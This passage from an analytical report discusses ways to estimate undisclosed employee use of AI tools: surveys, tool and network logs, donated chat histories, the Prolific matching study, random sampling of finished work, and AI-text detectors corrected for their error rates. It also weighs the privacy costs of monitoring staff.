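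Suppose that staff admit to only half of their unlogged outputs, and that colleagues had checked 30% of those too. The survey finds 250 unlogged outputs, and the hidden share appears to be 20%. The firm would estimate its coverage at 70%, which is above the true 63% but still much closer than the reported 80%. If the work that people refuse to admit is also the work that managers read most carefully, the estimate of r_U will be too low as well, which partly offsets the error in the hidden share.

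The firm can check one answer against its own records. Its log contains 2,000 of the 10,000 pieces finished each month, so employees should report logging one piece in five on average. If they report fewer, they may be understating their AI use or defining "a material part" more narrowly. If they report more, some are claiming to have logged work that they left out. A match would suggest that employees remember their work and understand the definitions, but it would be weaker evidence of honesty, because they risk nothing by admitting to work that is already in the log.

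## Finding undisclosed use in tool, network and chat records

Records of what people do on their computers don't depend on anyone admitting to AI use, but most cover only the tools, devices and networks that the employer controls. The analyst who wrote a market summary with a chatbot on her own phone probably wouldn't appear in any of the example firm's records. Most records also show only that someone used an AI tool, not what they made with it.

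### Logs of approved tools

An employer that provides a chatbot can log who used it and when, and sometimes what they typed. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* examined 11 months of chats from one hospital's secure tool, without users' names. Of the 30,503 conversation threads, 53.9% were for writing emails and documents, 9.1% were for manipulating text, 6.7% were for brainstorming, and some were unrelated to work.

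The hospital can't count outputs by counting threads, because an administrator might need three threads for one letter, draft five emails in a single thread, or brainstorm and use none of the ideas. It would have to match the threads with finished documents. Even sorting chats by purpose is error-prone. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that many occupations share.

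The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its staff use two approved chat tools with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department could not measure how widely staff used them for clinical work. The inspectors had to rely on indirect signs, such as the 10,997 active users of an internal discussion site about one of the tools. Staff had also shared 135 prompts, 56 of them for writing clinical notes.

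The department also couldn't identify which patient records staff had created with AI. This use was approved and hardly secret, but the outputs weren't logged. When the inspectors searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, they found no mention of AI. AI may have played no part in those incidents, or staff may have reported harm to a patient without knowing or saying that a chatbot had written the notes.

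A log of an approved tool also omits whatever staff do with other tools. Interviewees in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* reported that approved assistants, most often Microsoft Copilot, had not fully replaced public chatbots in their organisations. TVO, a public broadcaster in Ontario, reports that Copilot is the only chatbot approved for the province's civil service but accounts for 6% of the service's AI use. If AI outputs were divided between tools in the same way, a log that covered only Copilot would have a hidden share of 94%. The real share could be quite different, since much of the other use may be quick questions that lead to no output.

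### Network, browser and expense records

TVO took its figure from an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026). The audit also provides a recent measurement of workplace traffic by a body that does not sell security software. Civil servants visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and Microsoft's Defender security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. CP24 (2026) reports that thousands of civil servants used unsafe AI sites. A firm that searched its traffic for only the five or ten best-known chatbots would therefore miss many of the sites its staff use, though perhaps not much of their total use.

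A child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria had used ChatGPT to draft a court report, so the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing searched its network logs for July to December 2023. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website on a department device. The logs did not record what they had typed or what ChatGPT had produced.

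The department then emailed these employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. Their uses included document writing, but also translation, study and asking for explanations, which may not lead to any finished work for the department. Some of the others may have ignored the email, and some may have been reluctant to describe their AI use to an employer that had just found them in its logs.

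Researchers can sometimes infer why someone used a chatbot from the websites they opened before and after. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used household browsing data to compare the sites people visited around the time they used ChatGPT with those visited by similar households that never used it. The comparison was matched by age, income, day of the week and time of day. If ChatGPT users spend unusually long on a certain kind of site, they are probably using the chatbot for a related task. This method can show what a large group tends to use AI for, but not whether a particular report contains AI text.

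Network records can also miss AI use. Canale and Soulis point out that a company's network records do not cover laptops used outside the network or AI models that run entirely on a laptop. They do not cover personal phones on mobile connections either. When an AI program connects through a delivery network that it shares with unrelated services, its traffic may not be identifiable as AI traffic.

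Software installed on the laptop can fill some of these gaps. Canale and Soulis built a detector that looks for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out actions on the user's computer. In a test with 12 artificial agents on one workstation, it found each agent in most runs. However, a single scan had only about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that worked intermittently. A firm that scans hourly could easily miss an agent that takes five minutes to write a report.

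AI features inside ordinary software are harder to separate from other work. The security company Zscaler, cited by Rowe in *Risks of 'Shadow AI'*, says that these features are often active by default and escape older security filters. Zscaler has a commercial interest in this finding, but the difficulty is real. If a user clicks a button to have a word processor rewrite a paragraph, the employer may see only a connection to the word processor's maker, which would appear even without AI use.

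Expense claims probably reveal the least. Rowe describes a survey for the security firm BlackFog in which 58% of people who used unapproved AI tools relied on free versions, which leave nothing to claim. Someone hiding a paid subscription is also unlikely to claim it. A firm can learn from a claim that one of its teams uses a tool the firm didn't know about, but not how much, because a monthly subscription could have produced two hundred outputs or none.

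### Chat histories that workers donate

A person's own chat history contains the text of their conversations, which other records lack, and includes chats from phones and home computers. Researchers usually get these histories by asking people for them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and then uploaded it to the researchers' website. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and removed names and contact details on each participant's device before the upload.

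People who agree to donate their chat histories may differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of the chatbot service Character.AI who donated their chats with users who did not. Donors had used chatbots for longer, but people who interacted with them more intensively were less likely to donate. If the same were true of employees, donated histories would underrepresent some of the heaviest users. Employees who have hidden their AI use have an even stronger reason to refuse, especially if their employer is the one asking.

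### AI use in 712,930 research tasks

Sehgal and colleagues have come closest to observing undisclosed use directly. They linked ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers to records of their paid work on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to answer surveys and take part in experiments. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and their work records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

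Each Prolific record shows when the worker started and finished a task. Sehgal and colleagues kept tasks that lasted up to two hours and looked for those during which the worker had messaged ChatGPT. An AI model then read the messages and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied all or part of an answer. A submission counted if ChatGPT had made a material contribution, even if the task allowed its use, which is close to this report's definition of an AI output.

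| | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Workers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible submissions | 712,930 | 100% | 408 |
| Worker sent ChatGPT a message during the task | 12,564 | 1.76% | 325 (79.7%) |
| ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 7,100 | 1.00% | 279 (68.4%) |

More than two thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT for help at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The table also shows that visiting a chatbot doesn't always mean using its output. Even when a worker messaged ChatGPT during a task, it contributed to the answer in only 57% of cases. The rest included messages about something else and requests for help that did not produce an answer.

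The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions, about 217 each. The other 258 workers who had any help from ChatGPT made about ten assisted submissions each. Without the top 5%, 0.40% of submissions would have been assisted. Only 13.5% of workers had help with at least 2% of their submissions.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. They also approved all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and a clear instruction in the chat not to use AI. With approval rates this high, some researchers may be paying without reading each answer, so the 60 approvals are not evidence that people checked the work and missed the AI use. At the usual rejection rate of 0.3%, all 60 would be approved about five times in six, and the result is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 5% for such submissions.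 A firm should similarly be careful about treating a manager's approval as a review.

The study also included a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, whom Sehgal and colleagues did not select for AI use. When asked directly, 11.3% of 504 workers said they had used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The other 1,996 took part in a double list experiment, in which each person reports only how many statements are true. This method produced an estimate of 14.2% (95% confidence interval: 9.7% to 18.7%).

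Some precautions made the list experiment more reliable than many. Respondents had to solve a practice example correctly before continuing, and the researchers used two pilot surveys to choose statements that were seldom all true of the same person. They found no sign that adding the question about AI changed the answers to the other statements. But the difference between 11.3% and 14.2% has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the survey gives no clear evidence that people lied when asked directly, though the direct figure could still be about eight points too low.

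### How reliable the Prolific figures are

The survey and the chat histories give very different figures for the share of workers who have ever used AI on a study, partly because they cover different people. Everyone who donated a history used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey's respondents. If 68.4% of the survey's weekly users had used it on a study and nobody else had, the survey should have found about 43%. Even the upper end of the list experiment's interval is less than half of that.

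Forgetting could explain much of the rest. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question during one of a thousand studies may not remember it, or may not think of it as help with the study. A list experiment doesn't correct for forgetting, because it can only make people more willing to admit what they remember. Donors may also have used AI on more studies than other weekly users did, because they tended to be experienced workers, averaging nearly 1,750 submissions each.

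Mistakes by the AI model that read the chats could also have raised the 68.4%, because a single wrong judgement is enough to count someone as having used ChatGPT's help. The model judged only the submissions during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message, about 31 of the 1,750 per worker. If it wrongly marked 5% of the unassisted ones as assisted, a worker with 20 such submissions and no real assistance would have a 64% chance of being counted as assisted.

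The model's accuracy is uncertain because the check on it was small. One of the study's lead authors read the chats from 100 submissions and disagreed with the model about 12 of them. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These errors matter much less for the share of submissions, because the same 5% error rate would add only about 0.04 percentage points to it. Even if ChatGPT had helped with every submission during which someone sent it a message, the share would be 1.76%.

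That limit applies only to ChatGPT. Most of the donors (76.5%) also used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues did not collect those histories. If the workers got as much help from other services as from ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the true share would be 2%. But a sample of weekly ChatGPT users probably overstates AI use among Prolific workers in general. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the overall direction of the error is unclear.

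Who took part could also have affected the results. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the earlier study of chat histories, 767 completed it and donated theirs. The researchers later invited these 767 to upload their Prolific records, and 425 did. Those who uploaded their records had used ChatGPT about as often as those who did not, and the invitation did not say that the researchers had chosen them because of their chats. Both facts make it less likely that workers stayed away at that stage to hide something. But people in the much larger group who never donated a chat history may still have stayed away for that reason.

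The study also doesn't isolate undisclosed use, because the researchers usually didn't know whether the study a worker was completing allowed AI, or whether the worker told anyone they had used it. They could see that ChatGPT had offered an answer, but not whether the worker submitted it.

### Why 1% does not apply to office work

Prolific tasks often require a rating, a choice or a short opinion, which a worker can usually give faster than they could ask a chatbot for it. Office workers spend more of their time on emails, reports and code, where AI can save hours. In the hospital's chat log, more than half of the threads were for writing emails and documents. Workers in the Prolific data were also more likely to use ChatGPT on longer tasks. Sehgal and colleagues note that earlier estimates of AI use in online research range from 0% to 35%, and that some come from tasks chosen because people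 are likely to use AI for them, such as summarising scientific text.

Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in assistance on Prolific over more than three years. But Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that the share of US workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. If AI use at work depended mainly on familiarity with the tools, we would expect it to have risen on Prolific too.

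Even if accurate, the 1% is a share of all submissions, whereas the hidden share, *h*, is a share of only those made with AI. If 1% of the example firm's work were unlogged AI outputs, *h* would be 4.8%. At a firm with the same amount of work but only 100 logged outputs, the same 1% would give an *h* of 50%.

The finding that a few people account for most of the assistance is more likely to hold in offices, though perhaps less strongly. A Prolific worker can complete hundreds of short tasks with AI, but an employee who writes long reports finishes far fewer pieces, which limits how many she can leave unlogged. In the example firm, if 5% of employees (50 people) made 64% of the 1,000 unlogged outputs, each would make about 13 a month, more than the ten pieces that the average employee finishes.

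The matching method would also work less well in an office. Each Prolific task has a recorded start and finish, and Sehgal and colleagues kept only tasks of up to two hours. A chat message sent during a task is therefore a useful clue that the worker used AI for it. An employee may write a report over two weeks while using a chatbot every day for other things. Nearly every report would then overlap with some chat, and the researcher would have to compare the text of the chats with that of the report.

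### The case for and against monitoring employees

Official bodies that recommend monitoring mostly want to protect confidential information. TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, told the IRS to use its traffic logs to identify visits to external AI sites and to restrict further access, so that staff would not accidentally reveal sensitive information. Victoria's Information Commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff and to search regularly for new ones. A list of visited sites is enough for this purpose, because an employer can block a site without knowing what anyone did there. Measuring what share of AI use is undisclosed requires the content of the chats, which is far more intrusive to collect.

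Chat records could also have helped investigators in the Victorian case. The worker's court report understated the risk to a young child, and a team manager reviewed and approved it before a lawyer noticed the unusual language. The worker denied entering personal information into ChatGPT. The investigators concluded that the worker probably had, but they had to rely on colleagues' accounts and clues in the report because the department had no access to the chats. An employer has a much stronger reason to keep chat records for work where a mistake could harm someone this badly than for routine emails.

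Monitoring may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Some staff would use AI less, as the freelancers in Almog's image task did when an evaluator could see their choices. Others would move to their phones. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the employer offered no approved tool. If the example firm blocked chatbots on its laptops and staff switched to their phones, its network records would show a sharp fall in AI use, but the 1,000 unlogged outputs would remain.

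Chat records can also expose employees' private lives. *How People Use ChatGPT* warns that the life events someone mentions over several years of chats can identify them even with the names removed. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner says information is still personal if someone can reasonably work out whom it concerns, so deleting names does not necessarily put the chats outside the state's privacy rules. Those rules also restrict unnecessary or unfair collection of personal information. A public body that stored all its employees' chats to improve a coverage figure might find it hard to argue that this was necessary.

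In the EU, people have a right to obtain their own ChatGPT history, but this right does not extend to their employer. An employer can ask for a copy, but employees may not feel free to refuse, which makes their consent a weak legal basis for collecting it. The GDPR also requires employers to tell people what data they collect and why, and to collect no more than that purpose requires. The rules differ between countries, so a multinational firm may be able to keep records in one office that it could not keep in another.

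Some methods collect much less information. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to show users a notice when it finds an AI agent, without reading content or blocking anything. A firm could add a reminder to log any resulting output, but this would do more to reduce the share of undisclosed use than to measure it. To measure it, an outside researcher could ask a random sample of employees to compare their own chat histories with their last five pieces of work and report only the totals. The chats would stay on the employees' devices and help them remember what they had used AI for. The result would still depend on who agreed to take part and whether they reported the totals honestly.

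## Testing a random sample of finished work for AI use

Surveys miss people who won't admit to using AI, and computer records miss people who use it on their own devices, but the firm still has the work these people hand in. If it samples finished work at random, a market summary that an analyst wrote with a chatbot on her own phone is as likely to be picked as any other piece. The firm then has to find out which sampled pieces are AI outputs, either by asking the people who made them or by running a detector, which is software that looks for signs of AI in a text.

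### Drawing the sample

The example firm finishes 10,000 pieces in a month and draws a random sample of 800 from the 8,000 outside its AI log. Its log is correct, so about a fifth of a sample from all 10,000 would be pieces it already knows to be AI outputs. Sampling all finished work is useful when a firm doubts its log, because staff may have logged pieces that contain very little AI work.

The result applies only to the kinds of work on the list the firm samples from. Many firms keep reports and contracts in one system but have no list of the messages their staff send to customers. A firm that samples only from that system learns nothing about undisclosed AI use in the messages.

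A firm can also sample each kind of work separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. Visokay, Pan and colleagues did this for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from six groups of sites, because a simple random sample would have included few pages from the best-connected sites. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, but the share was about 6% for .gov and .edu addresses and 29.5% for .com. AI use may vary as much between kinds of work within a firm.

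### Asking authors how they made a piece

An interviewer can meet the person who produced each sampled piece, look at the drafts and any AI chats that person is willing to share, and reconstruct how the piece was made. The firm promises that nobody will be penalised, and an outside organisation conducts the interviews and reports only totals.

People may be more open about using AI when asked in person than in a formal declaration. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) mentions a random check of 200 research articles that found only two declarations of AI use. Its author, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers, writes that researchers often admit to using AI for many tasks when asked in person, though this is an impression from training sessions rather than a count.

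Unlike a detector, an interviewer can apply the firm's own definition of a material part, including to code, charts and ideas. The interviewer can also ask the author whether a colleague checked the piece, and the answers give the firm an estimate of r_U, the share of unlogged AI outputs that someone reviewed.

The main drawback is time. At 15 minutes each, 800 interviews take 200 hours. If everyone answers honestly and 100 of the 800 pieces are AI outputs, the firm estimates 1,000 unlogged outputs, with a 95% range of about 820 to 1,180. With 200 interviews, the range widens to about 630 to 1,370. Authors can also lie despite the promise. If they deny one AI output in five, the firm will estimate only about 800 outputs instead of 1,000, and it has no direct way to learn how many they denied.

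### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector can check 800 documents quickly and cheaply. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports costs per 1,000 documents of $376 for the commercial detector Pangram and $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job. The documents averaged about 750 words. At those prices, the example firm would pay about $300 to check its sample with Pangram or about $22 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

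Detectors miss some AI outputs and flag some human work. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI outputs that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of human work that it leaves unflagged. The flags therefore come from two sources:

Flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

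*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many research papers are AI-generated, calls this the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, after the two researchers who published it in 1978.

Suppose the example firm's detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 94 of the 800 pieces, or 11.75%. The true share is then (0.1175 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0975 ÷ 0.78 = 12.5%, or 1,000 of the 8,000 pieces. The table breaks down the 94 flags, although the firm can see only the last column.

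| | AI outputs | Human work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 686 | 706 |
| Total | 100 | 700 | 800 |

A different sample would have produced a slightly different number of flags. Allowing for this gives a 95% range of about 770 to 1,230 unlogged outputs, provided that the firm knows the detector's error rates exactly. If it has them wrong, the same 94 flags lead to quite different estimates:

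| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unlogged AI outputs | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 720 | 26% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1,175 | 37% |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 1,345 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 839 | 30% |

A small error in specificity matters because most of the sampled pieces are human work. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human pieces instead of 2%, a sample with 700 human pieces will contain 21 more false flags, which is a lot when there are only 94 flags in total.

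The firm can measure how often the detector misses AI text by running it on the known AI outputs in its log. It can measure the false-positive rate on documents its staff wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which are almost certainly human work. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* takes its false-positive rate from papers from 2020 to 2022, but assumes that the detector misses no AI text. With that assumption, the example firm's estimate would be about 800 instead of 1,000.

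These tests also need enough documents. If the detector flags four of 200 old reports, the measured specificity is 98%, but the true value could easily be from 95% to 99.5%. If the firm measures each rate on 200 documents, the range for unlogged outputs widens from 770–1,230 to about 700–1,300.

A firm that records reviews of all its work can also use the detector to estimate r_U, by applying the correction separately to reviewed and unreviewed pieces. Suppose colleagues had reviewed 380 of the 800 pieces and the detector flagged 31 of these. The formula gives 30 AI outputs among the reviewed pieces, and 70 among the other 420, which have 63 flags. Colleagues therefore reviewed 30 of the 100 AI outputs, or 30%. This assumes the detector is equally accurate for both groups, which may not be true if reviewers rewrite much of the text.

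### How accurate detectors are now

Recent tests show that the best detectors rarely mistake human prose for AI text and catch nearly all text written entirely by AI. Desai and colleagues used more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, including essays, news and fiction. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker, so the test was not fully independent. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on reviews of scientific papers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts from four academic fields, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check on mixed texts.

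| Test | Detector | Fully AI text flagged | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |
| Saha and colleagues | Pangram | 98.3% | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 97% | 0 of 306 |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | about 85% | 0 of 306 |
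| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 100% | 0 of 200 |

The smaller tests could miss a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text would still have about a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of 200 human-written documents. Saha and colleagues also warn that their human-written reviews, which come from a public dataset, may have been in the detectors' training data.

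Visokay and colleagues show how much a detector's performance can change outside the test set. They set a free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a standard collection. It then flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text fell from 0.899 to 0.725 when they removed test documents that overlapped with its training data. The commercial version flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, so a firm should not assume that a free detector performs as well as the paid one.

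Older detectors often mistook non-native English for AI text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports more reassuring results from running GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, and the study found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. An international firm should still test its detector on its own staff's writing, particularly in languages other than English, because Visokay and colleagues found that even the commercial version of Pangram caught only 71% of one collection of non-English AI text.

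### Edited text, code and short answers

Detectors are less consistent when a person and an AI tool have both worked on a text. Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite human-written abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When Saha and colleagues had AI models polish human-written reviews, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI and GPTZero labelled 3.4%.

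The two studies used different editing instructions and counted the results differently. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, and excluded reviews that a detector labelled "mixed" from their percentages. Definitions of edited text also vary. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through an AI model as AI prose, including a set of documents in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Six leading commercial models identified 77% to 81% of such texts. A firm that counts only material contributions might consider some of these flags errors.

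The sensitivity of 0.80 in the example is therefore plausible for a firm whose staff edit much of what AI writes. If half of the firm's AI outputs are pure AI text and the detector catches 97% of those, it needs to catch only 63% of the edited half to reach 0.80. But logged outputs may not be a good guide to sensitivity, because someone who hides AI use has more reason to rewrite the text. Software that disguises AI text can lower sensitivity much further, although the size of the drop varies between tests.

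Light AI editing also makes old documents a less reliable guide to specificity, because many of today's human reports contain AI-polished text and reports from before 2022 do not. Suppose staff have had a chatbot tidy the grammar in a tenth of the firm's human work, which falls short of a material contribution, and the detector flags half of these pieces. Specificity is then about 93% instead of 98%, and the firm should estimate about 540 unlogged outputs from the 94 flags instead of 1,000. The firm can guard against this error by interviewing the staff who wrote a random selection of flagged and unflagged pieces and comparing their accounts with the detector's results.

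The tests above all used prose, so they are little evidence of how well detectors work on code or figures. Using AI for code or figures may also leave no sign in the accompanying text. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) examined economics working papers and found that about four in five of those that disclosed AI use mentioned coding, data work, analysis or similar tasks. A detector flagged the introduction and body text as AI-like in only about one in seven of the disclosing papers. A firm that tested only the written part of its reports could miss most of this use.

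The same problem arises when AI supplies the ideas and a person writes them up. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately where the ideas and the prose came from. The six leading commercial models were right between 30% and 98% of the time on human-written texts with AI ideas, so the choice of model matters far more here than for prose.

Visokay and colleagues note that detectors are weakest on short text, and they excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended answers, which leaves out the ratings and multiple-choice questions common in online research. If 300 of the example firm's 800 sampled pieces were code, spreadsheets and brief emails, the detector's result would apply only to the other 500, and the firm would have to rely on interviews for those 300.

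### Estimating the share without judging any document

One can estimate how much of a collection is AI text without classifying any single document. Liang and colleagues (2025) do this for scientific papers by measuring how word frequencies have shifted since AI tools appeared.

To see how this works, suppose a certain word appears in 1% of human reports and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 2.25% of a firm's reports, AI wrote 12.5% of them, because that is the mixture that produces 2.25%:

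0.875 × 1% + 0.125 × 11% = 2.25%

The word is almost useless for judging a single report. Most AI reports don't contain it, and about four in ten of the reports that do were written by people. But the errors largely cancel out over a large collection. If the firm knows the two rates exactly, 8,000 reports give a margin of error of about three percentage points, and 800 give one of about ten. Real estimates combine many words, which makes them more precise.

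With this method, Liang and colleagues estimate that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science content and up to 9% of content in mathematics papers and the Nature journals. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites a similar study that put the figure for 2024 abstracts in the medical database PubMed at 13.5% or more.

The method suits organisations that want to know how much AI was used overall and don't need to know who used it. It requires a large collection of documents and good samples of human and AI writing of the same kind. A firm that took its human word frequencies from old sales emails and applied them to legal reports would mistake the lawyers' usual vocabulary for a sign of AI. The word frequencies of AI text may also change when staff switch to a newer model.

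### Detected and declared AI use

Scientific publishing offers the best comparisons between detected and declared AI use, because many journals require a declaration and the papers are easy to obtain. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. In the first quarter of 2025, the disclosure rate was 0.43%, and they estimated that the share of AI content was about 40 times as high. AI content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies.

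The ratio of 40 to 1 probably overstates concealment. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or an online form. Their method can't distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI wrote, and authors may not have known that polishing required a declaration. The ratio also compares a share of content with a share of papers, so it does not mean that exactly one in 40 authors who used AI declared it.

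The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) found a smaller gap. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024, compared with 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although disclosure was mandatory. If that percentage refers to authors whose text the detector flagged, at least four used AI for each one who disclosed it.

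Comparing a detector's results with authors' disclosures can also show how much AI use the detector misses. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in the journal JAMA Network Open by March 2025. The detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used AI. If we treat 40% as the sensitivity and assume a false-positive rate of 1%, correcting for both raises 11.2% to about 26%. This figure is rough because authors who declare AI use may use it differently from those who don't, and some of the declared uses may have left little AI text to find.

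Comparing only the number of papers that disclose AI use with the number that have flagged prose can hide how little the two groups overlap. In the economics papers, about one in seven disclosing papers had flagged prose, and about one in eight papers with flagged prose disclosed AI use. The two groups were therefore nearly the same size, and someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that almost everyone who used AI had disclosed it.

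Declarations are much more common in some places. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. But 95 ICLR submissions contained an identical statement, so some authors may have copied standard wording that gives little information about what they did. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied has required applicants since 2023 to sign a statement that they did not use generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, however, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector classified as AI-written.

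The 56% is a share of applicants, not essays. Each applicant wrote five essays, and in the two previous cycles, those who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written ones. If the average was the same in 2025, about 26% of all essays were AI-written. Isley and colleagues could not measure how many AI-written essays the detector missed, and believe the true figures are higher.

These ratios can't replace a firm's own sample. The example firm logs two AI outputs for every one it misses, a far better record than the journals', but its ratio could easily differ between emails and reports.

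### Why a flag should not decide an individual case

Correcting the total for detector errors does not correct individual results. If the example firm ran its detector on all 8,000 pieces each month, it would flag 940, including 140 that people had written themselves, and miss 200 AI outputs. If the detector's specificity were only 95%, nearly two in five of the flags in the firm's sample would be wrong. Better detectors reduce the problem but do not remove it. Saha and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 0.1% would produce 75 false accusations among the 75,000 reviews at one large conference.

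Accuracy also depends on the detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the articles labelled AI as human. Whether a check finds that an employee used AI could therefore depend on which detector the employer bought.

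The score is easy to misread. Schnell asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that AI wrote the text, the probability that the author used AI at some point, or the proportion of the text that looks like AI. A manager can't tell from any of these whether the employee broke a rule. Someone who wrote a report and had AI polish it, with permission, may get the same score as someone who had AI write the whole thing.

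Accusations of AI use are hard to settle, as two literary prizes show. Desai and colleagues describe how critics accused the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI; the writer was later cleared of misconduct. In October 2026, the Caine Prize placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues report that the writer denies using AI and that the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the paper was written.

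Detector results better justify action when a document is long, because a detector can test many passages separately. The NeurIPS conference rejected 178 position papers in 2026 largely because the detector flagged so many passages, though the conference also considered authors' declarations and patterns in their submissions. If mistakes occurred independently in each passage, a human-written paper would almost never have half of its passages flagged. But Saha and colleagues point out that one person's style may trigger the same mistake throughout a paper.

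Without detectors, managers would have to rely on their own suspicions, which may be worse. In the study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers could tell AI-written essays from human ones better than chance, but much less accurately than commercial detectors, and they gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written. A sensible compromise is to treat a high detector score as a reason to talk to the author, as *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* suggests for journal editors. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation as well.

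A firm that wants to measure its hidden share has another reason not to use the same sample to investigate individuals. Staff who expect consequences are less likely to answer interviewers honestly and may put more effort into disguising AI text. A warning alone may have little effect on the text. *Can Humans Detect AI?* found that writers who knew a detector would scan their work copied from the chatbot almost as closely as those who didn't. But the experiment had only 21 writers, and none of them had anything at stake.

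The outside organisation that runs the detector should therefore remove authors' names, report only totals and delete the results for individual pieces. It also needs the firm's permission to process confidential documents, since sending a client's report to a commercial detector discloses it to another company. Free detectors that run on the firm's own computers avoid that disclosure, but they make more mistakes. The best of the three that Saha and colleagues tested identified only 70% of fully AI-generated reviews.

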